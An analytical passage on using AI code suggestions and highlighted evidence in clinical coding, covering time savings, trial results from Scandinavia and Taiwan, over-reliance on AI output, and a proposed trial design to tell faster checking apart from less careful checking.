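Suppose a coder has ten suggested codes to check. For each code, finding the relevant passage takes 60 seconds and reading it in context takes 15, so the job takes 12.5 minutes. Now suppose the system highlights a passage for each code and eight of the ten highlights are good. The coder needs 15 seconds for each of those eight codes. For each of the other two, the coder spends 15 seconds on the bad highlight and then 75 seconds finding and reading the right passage. The total is five minutes. A bad highlight adds 15 seconds but does not lead to a wrong code, because the coder can see that the passage does not support the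 code.

Easier checking might also reduce over-reliance. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently, but also that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A highlighted diagnosis that a coder can read in context should be safer than a paragraph of argument, but this needs testing.

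Trials in coding have so far tested suggested codes more than highlighted evidence. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) analysed 15 participants who each coded ten longer and ten shorter Swedish discharge summaries. They coded one set with a tool that suggested five to seven codes and the other manually. The tool cut the median time by 123 seconds, or 46%, on the longer summaries but made no significant difference on the shorter ones. Accuracy was higher with the tool for both sets (67% against 62%, and 70% against 60%), but with so few people these differences could be due to chance. The longer summaries averaged only 307 words, less than a fifth of the average in MIMIC-IV, so on typical American records the tool might save more time, or its suggestions might be harder to check.

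Coders also saved time in the Taiwanese trial by Dai and colleagues, which yielded 10,688 usable records from routine work. Chomutare and colleagues describe an earlier Taiwanese tool that improved coders' median F1 score from 0.832 to 0.922 but saved them little time.

Both trials compared suggested codes with manual coding, so neither can separate the effect of showing evidence from the effect of suggesting a code. Faster coding is also hard to interpret, because coders can save time by checking more quickly or by checking less. A coder who accepted every suggestion without checking it would be the fastest, and with a good model would still be fairly accurate on average.

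A trial could distinguish these possibilities by giving all coders the same suggestions, some deliberately wrong, and showing highlighted evidence to only half of them. The wrong suggestions should have plausible highlights, such as a diagnosis withdrawn in a later note. If the coders with highlights finished sooner and rejected as many wrong codes as the others, they would be checking faster. If they finished sooner but rejected fewer wrong codes, at least some of the time saved would have come from less accurate checking.
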